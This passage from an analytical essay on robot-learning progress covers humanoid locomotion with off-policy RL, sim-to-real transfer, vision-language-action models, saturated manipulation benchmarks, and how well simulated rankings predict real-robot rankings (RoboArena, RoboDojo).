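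FastTD3 solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor. Earlier methods had failed at many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours. The researchers then ran a FastTD3 policy on a Booster T1, which they believe was the first documented use of an off-policy method on a real full-size humanoid. The policy controlled 12 joints, with the arms and waist fixed. By December 2025, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) had extended the approach to all the joints, adding rough ground and, in the hardest setting, a push every one to three seconds.

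Seo and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one algorithm and not another. With a reward that other researchers had tuned for PPO, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid trained with PPO learned to walk naturally, while one trained with FastTD3 made jerky arm movements that would have been unusable on the real robot. Stronger penalties produced a smooth gait with FastTD3, but with PPO the robot learned slowly and walked too slowly. Comparing scores under either reward would therefore have been a poor way to judge which algorithm could produce a usable gait.

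*FlashSAC*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, has the most direct comparison with PPO on a real humanoid. Both methods trained a 29-joint G1 with the same reward and transfer techniques. *FlashSAC* reports stable walking on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, compared with three hours for PPO. To climb real stairs 15 centimetres high without cameras, the robot needed about four hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO.

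FlashSAC's advantage over PPO depends on the robot, and it was only slight on four-legged robots and simple grippers. *FlashSAC* argues that PPO's latest batch of samples covers too little of what a body with many joints can do, while a store of ten million older samples covers much more. FlashSAC draws each sample only about four times on average, so the variety of the stored data probably matters more than heavy reuse.

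At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). The time reflects motors and mechanical design as well as training, so it can't be credited to better algorithms alone. According to the same article, no robot could yet reliably do a household's laundry from basket to ironing. Sprinting, much like HalfCheetah, involves a predictable track and a fixed finish line, whereas a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

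### Cheap simulation as a substitute for sample efficiency

These results suggest that cheap simulation stood in for sample efficiency. The arithmetic is simple:

training time = samples needed ÷ samples processed per second

Between January 2019 and September 2021, the training time for an ANYmal policy fell from four hours to under 20 minutes, at least a twelvefold drop, even though the later policy had a harder task. Training got faster mostly because the number of samples processed per second rose about sevenfold, from 17,000 to 123,000, while the number of samples used fell by a factor of only 1.7. The policies were trained with TRPO and PPO, which are not among the off-policy methods behind almost all of Dorner's record. In May 2020 Yang and Jain still described sample efficiency as a bottleneck, especially for legged robots. Five months later Lee and colleagues reported a robot that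 walked through forests after training on 800 million samples.

A forecaster who tracked simulator speed would have done better than one who tracked sample counts, but speed alone wasn't enough. ANYmal couldn't take one step with the wrong motor model, however many samples it had trained on, and Lee and colleagues couldn't train a policy for rough ground without the privileged teacher. Neither benchmark scores nor sample counts measured progress on these two problems.

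The best evidence for the sample-efficiency trend comes from physical robots. From December 2018 to August 2022, the samples needed to learn to walk with this family of off-policy methods fell from 160,000 to 20,000, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Extrapolating from Dorner's 11-month average for simulated tasks would have given 10,000, which is off by only a factor of two. The improvement came partly from the same techniques as in simulation, since Smith and colleagues found that steadier critics and more updates per sample produced the gain. Dorner's cautious suggestion that robots might learn in the real world was a good forecast.

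The trend still rests on only two points, from robots with different command rates. The 2019 Minitaur learned from fewer minutes of movement than the 2022 robot because it had a built-in gait. The forecast also came true for an approach that the most capable walking robots didn't use.

Humanoids provide a second argument for sample efficiency. They suggest that large numbers of simulated samples can replace it only while those samples are quick to generate relative to the number a task needs. In its tests on fast simulators, *FlashSAC* used 50 million samples per task and gave PPO 200 million, and the PPO runs took about three times as much computing. *FlashSAC* expects stored data to become more valuable as robots rely on cameras and simulators model more complicated contacts, because both make each sample slower to produce. Even so, 50 million samples is 2,500 times what the A1 needed to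 learn to walk on real ground, so the method returns to reusing data but not to the earlier trend toward fewer samples.

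## Simulated manipulation scores and what replaced them

A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, but a robot that handles objects also has to control the objects, and the simulator has to model them too. Partly for that reason, many researchers now train robot arms on human demonstrations rather than by trial and error in simulation.

### Why objects are harder to simulate than ground

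A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, and the ground doesn't move. When a robot hand turns a block, several contacts form and break at once, and each one moves both the block and the fingers. A small error in the simulated friction might make a foot slip a little, but it can make a hand drop the block.

The essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out that a researcher who wants a real robot to stack blocks can buy some blocks. To simulate the task, someone has to set each object's shape, mass and friction, check that contact between objects is realistic, and write the test for success. Cloth, food and liquids are harder to simulate than rigid blocks because they change shape and need different calculations.

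Manipulation also usually requires cameras. Lee and colleagues' ANYmal could cross rough ground blind because its joint readings showed what its feet had hit, but an arm can't locate a cup that way without knocking it over. The simulator therefore has to draw realistic images as well as compute forces.

All this makes simulation slow. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran six simulated homes on one graphics card and got 33 steps per second in total. Rudin and colleagues collected 123,000 samples per second from their walking robots. Collecting the 147 million samples behind that walking policy takes under 20 minutes at their rate, but would take more than seven weeks at 33 per second. The comparison is a bit unfair because the household robot has three cameras and a large policy to run, but household tasks generally need both.

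### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

The best-known attempt to train manipulation entirely in simulation came from OpenAI. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) taught a five-fingered Shadow hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block. The reward at each step was

reward = reduction in the angle to the target + 5 for reaching it − 20 for dropping the block

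The simulated hand, built in MuJoCo, differed from the real one in ways the team couldn't fix. Tendons pull the real fingers, while the simulator applied torques directly to the joints. The real fingertips are soft, but the simulated ones were rigid. The team didn't use the hand's touch sensors because their readings depended on factors such as air pressure and temperature, which would have been difficult to model.

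To compensate, they used large-scale domain randomisation, varying masses by up to 50%, friction by up to 30%, and also gravity. They gave the policy a memory so that it could adapt during an episode to a heavy block or a slow finger. They trained it with PPO on about two years of simulated experience per hour, generated by 384 machines.

OpenAI's next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), introduced automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of conditions as the policy improves. VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube* puts the total training at 13,000 years of simulated experience.

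Before trying the method on the cube, the team tested it on the older block task. The table gives the average number of targets reached in a row, with a maximum of 50.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Manual randomisation | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic randomisation, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
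| Automatic randomisation, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the third and fourth rows had almost the same simulated score, but on the real hand one scored 13.3 and the other 2.7, a difference of about five times. The simulated test used the manual randomisation, which favoured the policy that had trained on it. The real scores are rough because each comes from only ten trials, but the gap is still large. Real scores from different times may also not be comparable. The 2018 policy's real score fell by almost four-fifths although the policy was unchanged, presumably because OpenAI had changed the hand and its surroundings.

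The same problem was more severe in the system that located the block or cube from camera images. Trained without randomised images, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Training with them raised the simulated error to 6.5 degrees but cut the real error to 7.8.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube* reports that the robot hand succeeded on 60% of scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo and 20% of the hardest, which take 26. A conventional solving program chose the moves, so these rates measure how reliably the hand carried them out. The result was remarkable for 2019, but a hand that still fails on four in five of the hardest scrambles after 13,000 years of simulated practice is far from a useful product.

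*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning in simulation is still the standard way to teach a hand to turn objects, because such skills are hard to demonstrate. Later systems worked with new objects and with the palm facing down. The survey also describes a touch simulator that let a policy control a real hand's grip force without further training, so touch can now be simulated well enough for at least some tasks.

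### Copying people with large networks

For most other manipulation, the main approach is now the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it on recordings of people steering robots. According to *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), the best VLAs can work in unfamiliar settings, transfer skills between robots and carry out long tasks.

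Larchenko and colleagues built on π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence. The larger part of the model processes the images, and a smaller part, called the action expert, produces the next 30 sets of motor commands at once, enough for about a second of movement.

The action expert can't simply output the average of what people did. If half of them reached round the left of a mug and half round the right, the average would go straight through the mug. Instead, it learns to turn random noise into one plausible movement. During training, the software mixes each recorded command with noise:

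noisy command = t × noise + (1 − t) × recorded command

The network is given the noisy command and learns to predict the noise minus the recorded command. Suppose the recorded command is 0.6, the noise is −0.2 and t is 0.5. The noisy command is the average of the two, 0.2, and the correct prediction is −0.8. Subtracting half of −0.8 from 0.2 gives the recorded command, 0.6. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in a few small steps.

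This procedure uses no reward or trial and error, so Dorner's sample counts don't apply to it. The scarce resource is people's time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls data the biggest constraint on these models.

Recent gains have often come from getting more out of the same demonstrations. Larchenko and colleagues decided that their 2025 model was undertrained, so they worked mostly on training it longer and more efficiently. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. After basic training, it completed 21.3% of its simulated household tasks. With extra modules for groups of tasks and particular skills, and better tracking of the robot's progress through each task, the full system completed 40.9%. The training data were the same human demonstrations throughout,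 apart from some successful runs by another team's policy. A more sample-efficient version of SAC would not have helped either team.

Data efficiency still matters here, but it means needing fewer demonstrations, and progress in one kind of efficiency is weak evidence of progress in the other.

### Trial and error on real arms

Policies trained to copy demonstrations can learn to recover from mistakes through further practice. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many episodes because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovery. When they added generated recoveries to the training of a policy for turning on a radio, its success rate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. On a coffee-making task, the average score rose from 0.267 to 0.367 after human corrections were added, although that difference could have been due to chance. The team didn't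 have the resources to do this for 100 tasks.

Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine (2024) had already addressed the problem on physical arms in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with demonstrations, then lets the arm practise while a person takes over whenever it gets into trouble. An off-policy method trains on all of this experience. The arms learned to insert memory into a computer, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, they succeeded nearly every time. On average, their success rate was about twice that of policies trained by imitation, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

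HIL-SERL is good evidence for the old forecast. It uses the same family of methods as most of Dorner's record, and it would be impractical if those methods needed tens of millions of samples. But each policy learned one task in one setting, with a person standing by. HIL-SERL's training hours also can't be plotted on Dorner's graph, which covers only policies trained from scratch.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied trial and error to a full VLA. In its Recap method, the robot attempts a task many times and people correct some of its mistakes. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and the software uses those estimates to label each action as helpful or unhelpful. The VLA trains on all the data, including the labels, and during deployment it is prompted to produce only helpful actions. One robot trained this way made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and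 on some of the hardest tasks Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Halving failures is a big gain for a machine that has to work all day. But Recap improved a model that earlier training had already made fairly good at the tasks, so the result doesn't show how much practice a robot would need from scratch.

### Scores near the ceiling

RLBench is a suite of simulated arm tasks, such as picking up objects, stacking them and operating simple mechanisms. Stanford HAI tracks an 18-task version in which every method gets 100 demonstrations per task. The best average success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026. Since the number of demonstrations is fixed, the rise came from methods getting better at learning from the same examples, not from collecting more of them for these tasks. However, the tasks are short and the scenes are controlled.

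LIBERO, another simulated suite, gives an arm written instructions for tabletop tasks. Its scores are now so high that they barely separate good methods. Larchenko and colleagues cite results for MolmoAct2, a recent VLA, which scored 94.15%, 95.15% or 95.90% depending on how many noisy copies of each example it used in training. A new method's one-point lead on LIBERO may therefore come only from better training settings.

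RoboEval had an even more crowded top in November 2026. According to Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, the three leading entries were too close to rank on the official 50 trials per task, so the organisers ran 1,000 new trials per task for each. The success rates were 99.3%, 99.1% and 98.9%. (The winner was a VLA improved by off-policy reinforcement learning, so trial and error has returned in simulation too.)

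Two 2025 papers tested whether high LIBERO scores reflect general skill. *LIBERO-Plus* changed the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the arrangement of objects, among other things. Under modest changes, success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. The policies were most sensitive to the camera position and the starting pose. They mostly ignored the instruction, so changing it had little effect.

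*LIBERO-PRO* found that models scoring above 90% could fall to zero when the objects, starting positions, instructions or surroundings changed. Some still made grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and some behaved the same when the instruction was gibberish. These policies had largely memorised movements that worked in the original scenes.

The perturbed tests are harsh in that a policy trained with only one camera position can't be expected to handle another, and more varied training data might solve much of the problem. But a robot in a home will regularly encounter moved cameras and rearranged kitchens, so the lower scores are more relevant for forecasting than the ordinary LIBERO scores, which rose partly because policies fit the benchmark better.

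### "Real household tasks" in the AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026* lists "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks" among its highlights. It contrasts this with the 89.4% on RLBench, which it describes as a result from software simulations, and concludes that the gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes is wide.

The 12% also comes from a simulation. It is the winning result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which used 50 tasks from a larger set called BEHAVIOR-1K. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the winners completed 12.4% of the attempts in the held-out test. Stanford's *Call for Participation* describes BEHAVIOR-1K as a "comprehensive simulation benchmark for embodied AI and robotics". The robot, the houses and everything in them exist only in a program called OmniGibson. Even the demonstrations come from people steering a simulated robot,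 according to Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026). The AI Index also calls BEHAVIOR-1K a simulation benchmark later in the same chapter.

Stanford chose the tasks by asking people what they wanted robots to do. The tasks are "real" in that sense, which may be why the highlight uses the word. But the figure didn't come from robots working in homes, so comparing it with RLBench can't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

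It mostly measures the difference between short tasks and long ones. The 2025 BEHAVIOR tasks took people 6.6 minutes on average and up to 14, according to the winners' report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The robot has to drive between rooms, use two arms and get every part of the job right. The winners' Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieved, was 26%.

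The AI Index may well be right that real homes are much harder than laboratories, but it has no figure for real homes here. The winner of the next challenge, in 2026, completed 48.2% of its attempts, so if the 12% were a measure of real housework, robots would have become four times as good at it in a year.

### How difficulty shapes the curve

Small failure rates compound over a long task. If a robot succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. The table compares a two-step task with a 19-step one.

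| Success at each step | Two-step task | 19-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 14% |
| 95% | 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% |

When a robot's success rate per step rises from 70% to 80%, its score improves noticeably on the short task but barely on the long one. Between 90% and 99%, the short-task score nears its maximum while the long-task score rises fastest. The same improvement can therefore look like a plateau or rapid progress, depending on the length of the task.

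The arithmetic fits the two numbers in the AI Index quite well. If a task had nineteen steps and a robot completed each at RLBench's rate of 89.4%, it would finish the task 12% of the time. The rate per step would only need to rise to about 96% to match the 48.2% of the 2026 BEHAVIOR winner. This is only an illustration, because real tasks don't divide into equal, independent steps and a robot can sometimes recover from a mistake. But it shows how a much smaller rise in skill could raise the score fourfold.

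The choice of tasks matters as well as their length. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy had a Q-score of at least 0.75 on 13 of the 100 tasks in the 2026 challenge and zero on eight, so the organisers could have raised or lowered its average a good deal by choosing different tasks. They did change the list between the two years, and several other things with it:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
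| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Houses or other large scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Average human time per task | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Time limit | 2 × human time | 1.5 × human time |
| Best success rate on the private test | 12.4% | 48.2% |

He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, reported their results for the old and new tasks separately. Their system completed 38.1% of attempts on the 50 old tasks and 43.8% on the 50 new ones, so the new tasks were a little easier for it. But 38.1% is still three times the previous year's best on the same tasks, even though the system had less time. The 38.1% comes from the public test scenes, but the system did about equally well on the private ones. Most of the improvement was therefore genuine, at least in the simulator.

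The rise in the winning score from 2025 to 2026 was much larger than the improvement of any one method. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, raised their learned policy's Q-score on the old tasks from 0.260 to 0.371. That score would have won the previous year by a wide margin, but the 2026 winner reached 0.683 on the full set. The Chinese news report *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (网易, 2026) says that the winning team, from Huawei, had AI coding agents write and refine robot-control programs that ran alongside learned policies. It also says that entries rose from 18 to 57. With three times as many teams trying, the best result would probably have risen even if the typical team had improved only slightly.

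Repeated attempts at the same test can also inflate a score. In the 2025 challenge, the winners completed 62 of 500 private attempts and the runners-up completed 57. On the public scenes, which teams could use during development, the runners-up led 14.4% to 11.2%. In 2026, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reported 45.4% on the public scenes for a system called A²-MEAS, while an entry with that name got 32.0% on the private test. The two systems may not have been identical, but a forecaster should use private results where they exist.

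*Embodied First Exam* (2026) showed the effect of a suite's difficulty by running the same AI agents on tasks from 22 suites. Counting a test as solved if any of the three strongest agents passed it, the agents solved more than half of the tests in eight suites and at most half in the other 14, including BEHAVIOR-1K. Success also varied by type of task, from 38% of attempts at moving objects to 11% of attempts at using tools.

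*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* warns that with so many suites available, developers can choose the ones that suit their methods. Forecasters have the same freedom. In November 2026, a forecaster who followed RoboEval would have seen a success rate of 99.3%, with almost no room to improve, while one who followed BEHAVIOR would have seen a rate that had nearly quadrupled in a year but could at most double from there.

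## Whether simulated rankings match real-robot rankings

A simulator can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a robot will succeed and still rank two policies correctly. A correct ranking is often enough for a developer choosing which policy to try on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues asked whether simulated tests of navigation predict real performance. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), early studies of this kind showed that good simulated results don't guarantee good real ones. Developers have to check even a realistic-looking simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot.

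Li, Hsu and colleagues brought the idea to robot arms in 2024 with a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER. They took policies trained on real-world data and tested them in simulated versions of real scenes, with the simulated robot and objects placed over a picture of the real background. They wanted the simulation to rank the policies in the same order as real-robot tests, even if the success rates differed.

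### Three measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when we plot each policy's simulated success rate, x, against its real success rate, y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y, and the sums run over all the policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line.

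Spearman rank correlation uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a policy's simulated rank and its real rank, and none of the n policies tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

This treats a swap between two nearly equal policies as seriously as a swap between a good one and a bad one. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which comes from SIMPLER, takes the size of the mistake into account. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, their violation is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV averages each policy's worst violation:

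MMRV = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Zero is the best possible result.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 40%, 20% and 25% of simulated attempts, and in 80%, 50% and 45% of real ones. The simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order. The Pearson correlation still looks excellent, at 0.93. The Spearman correlation is only 0.5, because one swap changes a ranking of three policies a lot. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.033, close to the perfect score of 0, because B and C differ by only 5 percentage points in reality. None of the three measures shows that the simulated success rates are about half the real ones.

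### RoboArena as the yardstick

Researchers have compared the rankings from several recent simulators with RoboArena's real-robot rankings. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities who all used DROID, a standard set-up with one arm and a two-fingered gripper on a movable table. Each evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task, and ran two policies on it without knowing which was which, then scored both and picked the better one.

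The standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

probability that evaluators prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If policy A is stronger by 1, evaluators should prefer it about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for each task's difficulty, since we learn little from a comparison if the task is so hard that both policies fail.

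RoboArena collected 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. For each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, and all 4,284 attempts were used to produce a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than rankings from a conventional real-robot test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. This result somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the reference came from the same scenes and tasks. Still, it shows that a small test on real robots can also give misleading rankings.

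### Simulators that agree with real robots

The best results show close agreement between simulation and real robots. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested policies in them without extra training. They compared simulated success at picking up objects with real-robot results on 752 RoboArena picking tasks, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing drawers, cupboards and the like, the correlations were positive but less certain, because there were fewer real attempts.

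Picking is one of the simplest tasks for a robot arm, and the simulated test required only that the object rise by a centimetre. The real-robot scores included partial credit. Even so, the result is strong evidence that simulation can rank policies on this skill.

NVIDIA runs RoboLab, a simulated leaderboard with 120 tasks, and reports that its rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, though the leaderboard page gives no coefficient. Among VLAs, π0.5 succeeds in 28.0% of RoboLab attempts, π0-FAST in 15.5% and π0 in 5.0%.

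*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the physics engine with a network trained on DROID recordings to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each command. A policy sends commands, the network generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. The researchers started each simulated attempt from the first images of a real RoboArena attempt and had a language model grade the resulting video from 0 to 5. Across eight policies, the Pearson correlation with RoboArena was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. The whole exercise took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

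Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, built a simulated copy of a real workspace from a short video and tested three policies in the simulation and on the real arm. One task was to put a block in a bowl, and the other was to put two pieces of fruit on a plate. The simulated ranking of the policies matched the real one on both tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones in every case but one, where the two were equal. With 15 attempts per policy, that gap is only one or two attempts, but it nearly always went the same way, so the simulation was probably a bit too hard.

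In all four projects, researchers trained the policies mostly or entirely on real-world recordings and used the simulator to test them. Policies for HalfCheetah and similar tasks learn inside the simulator, where they can learn to exploit its errors. The high correlations in the four projects are therefore weak evidence about policies trained in simulation. OpenAI trained its block-turning policies in simulation, and two of them had nearly equal scores there but differed fivefold on the real robot hand.

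### Ropes, colours and disagreements between real tests

An ordinary simulator can fail badly on soft objects. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of policy on real demonstrations and saved copies at several stages of training. They tested these copies on packing a plush toy into a box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. In IsaacLab, a widely used simulator, they had to represent the rope as a chain of rigid links and couldn't get the toy to behave stably.

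They then built their own simulator, which reconstructed the scene's appearance from phone scans and modelled each object as a mesh of weights and springs. They fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling the object. The table gives Pearson correlations with the real success rates.

| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacLab | Not tested | 0.237 | 0.649 |
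| Purpose-built | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Purpose-built, colours not matched | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Purpose-built, physics not fitted | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |

On two of the three tasks, including the rope task, leaving out the colour correction hurt results more than leaving out the fitted physics. A policy that sees the wrong colours can misjudge where things are, and then accurate physics doesn't help much. The high correlations also came from a simulator built around these particular objects. That suits a developer testing one task, but public benchmarks use general-purpose simulators.

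*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three general-purpose simulators on nine tabletop tasks, matched in simulation and on a real DROID arm. It tested five VLAs while varying the camera image, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. The average Spearman correlation with the real-robot ranking was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot when the instructions varied, but its correlation was zero when the images varied.

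Training the policies briefly on demonstrations from REALM raised its average to 0.875, apparently because they then had less trouble with the simulator's unfamiliar look. Too much of this training made the policies insensitive to some changes that mattered on the real robot.

The real-robot ranking in this later study also disagrees with RoboArena's. In RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues found π0-FAST the strongest of seven policies, ahead of π0. In the later study, π0 beat π0-FAST on the real arm under all four kinds of variation. Both studies used the same type of robot, but the later one gave the policies extra training and ran only five real attempts per task and condition. A simulator's ranking of these two policies can't match both real-robot results.

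### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent comparison. It has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups that test generalisation to new scenes, memory, precision, long sequences of steps, and instructions absent from the training data. It also has 18 real tasks, six for each of three different two-armed robots, such as stacking bowls, inserting a charger and hanging up mugs. The published results date from 3 July 2026, before the language-model results discussed in the next section.

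The team trained and tested 30 policies in simulation, most with three seeds and 50 attempts per task for each seed. They tested ten on the real robots, with ten attempts per task. Three people scored each real attempt without knowing which policy made it.

The best policy in simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, completed 8.8% of attempts. Experienced human operators, who controlled the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment, completed 76%. The best policy on the real robots, π0.5, completed 23 of 180 attempts (12.8%), while human operators succeeded every time. Hy-Embodied wasn't among the ten policies tested on real robots, so the difference between the two top scores doesn't show that policies do better in reality. π0.5 did do better on the real tasks than in simulation, where it completed 6.9%, but so did the human operators, so the simulated tasks may be harder or the simulated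 robot more awkward to control.

RoboDojo also reports an average score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partly finished tasks. The table uses that score to rank the ten policies tested in both halves.

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score | Simulated rank | Real rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.41 | 22.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 10.13 | 7.6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.93 | 7.9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
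| StarVLA-α | 6.40 | 4.1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.82 | 9.0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| π0 | 3.48 | 5.8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2.85 | 5.9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.48 | 12.0 | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| DM0 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 70, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 70) ÷ (10 × 99) ≈ 0.58

The Pearson correlation is 0.70. With scores written as fractions, MMRV is about 0.045, which would normally count as good. It is low here mainly because nearly all the real scores are low, so even a serious ranking error involves a gap of only a few points.

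More than half of the 70, the sum of squared rank differences, comes from InternVLA-A1, which ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. Eleven of its 13 real successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, so it could easily have finished lower with a slightly different list of real tasks. The correlation among the other nine policies is 0.77.

Chen and colleagues warn that they didn't design the two halves as matched pairs. The tasks differ, two of the three real robots don't appear in the simulated half, and the policies trained on separate sets of demonstrations for each half. The 0.58 therefore reflects ordinary differences between the two sets of tasks as well as the simulator's errors, so it isn't a fair grade for the simulator. This loose comparison may still be more relevant to a forecaster than a carefully matched one, because someone who uses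 a simulated leaderboard to predict how real robots will perform usually has different tasks in mind and no digital copy of the place where the robot will work.

Some differences do come from the physical robot. DM0 sent such unstable commands that people had to watch it closely or step in. Jerky commands that might only lower a policy's score in simulation can break something on real hardware.

### How a few policies can produce a high correlation

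Of RoboDojo's ten policies, π0.5 was clearly the best and two could do almost nothing. Any reasonable test would rank those three roughly correctly, and they account for most of the agreement between the simulated and real rankings. The Spearman correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.19 without the bottom two, and to −0.21 when π0.5 is also left out. Among the remaining seven policies, then, a better simulated rank went with a slightly worse real one.

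Seven policies are too few to show that the true relation is negative, and several of their real scores are nearly tied. When the team repeated the real tests for three policies, the overall score typically varied by up to 1.2 points from one round to the next. GR00T-N1.7 and π0 are 0.1 points apart. Another round of real tests might change the order of policies with such close scores, so a simulator can't be expected to reproduce it.

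The same effect can make the results of other studies look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues included copies of their policies from early in training, which were much worse than later ones. On RoboLab, π0.5 succeeds more than five times as often as π0. It's useful to know that a simulator can distinguish such policies, but developers often have to choose between policies that are much closer in performance.

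When only a few policies are compared, the simulated ranking can also match the real one by chance. A random order of three policies is completely right one time in six, so DREAM's correct rankings on its two tasks are encouraging but not remarkable. With five policies, the chance is one in 120. For RoboDojo's ten policies, about 4% of random orders would match the real order at least as well as the simulated one did.

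Each success rate is an estimate. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 15 attempts has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added more attempts in more varied scenes, as one would expect if much of the disagreement in small tests is noise. Noise in the real results usually lowers the measured correlation, so some simulators may predict real results better than their published figures suggest.

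Details of the simulated test can also change the models' ranking or the gaps between their scores. When Kim and colleagues worded instructions like those in DROID's data, π0 came within a point of π0.5 at picking, but with other wording it was 14 points behind. In RoboDojo's generalisation tests, Hy-Embodied scored highest in the standard scenes, at 22.0. When the team randomised the lighting, background, clutter and objects, it fell to seventh, at 1.6.

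### When developers aim at the leaderboard

Researchers usually validate a simulator with policies that weren't built to do well in it. Once its leaderboard matters, developers have an incentive to tune their policies to its camera angles, objects and scoring rules. Simulated scores can then rise while real performance stays the same, and the correlation measured earlier no longer holds. Atreya and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it, and expect that even RoboArena could be affected.

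RoboArena has some protection because evaluators choose new tasks and don't know which policies they are testing. A developer can't practise on the exact test in advance. But Atreya and colleagues haven't tested how much the rankings would change if evaluators deliberately gave false ratings.

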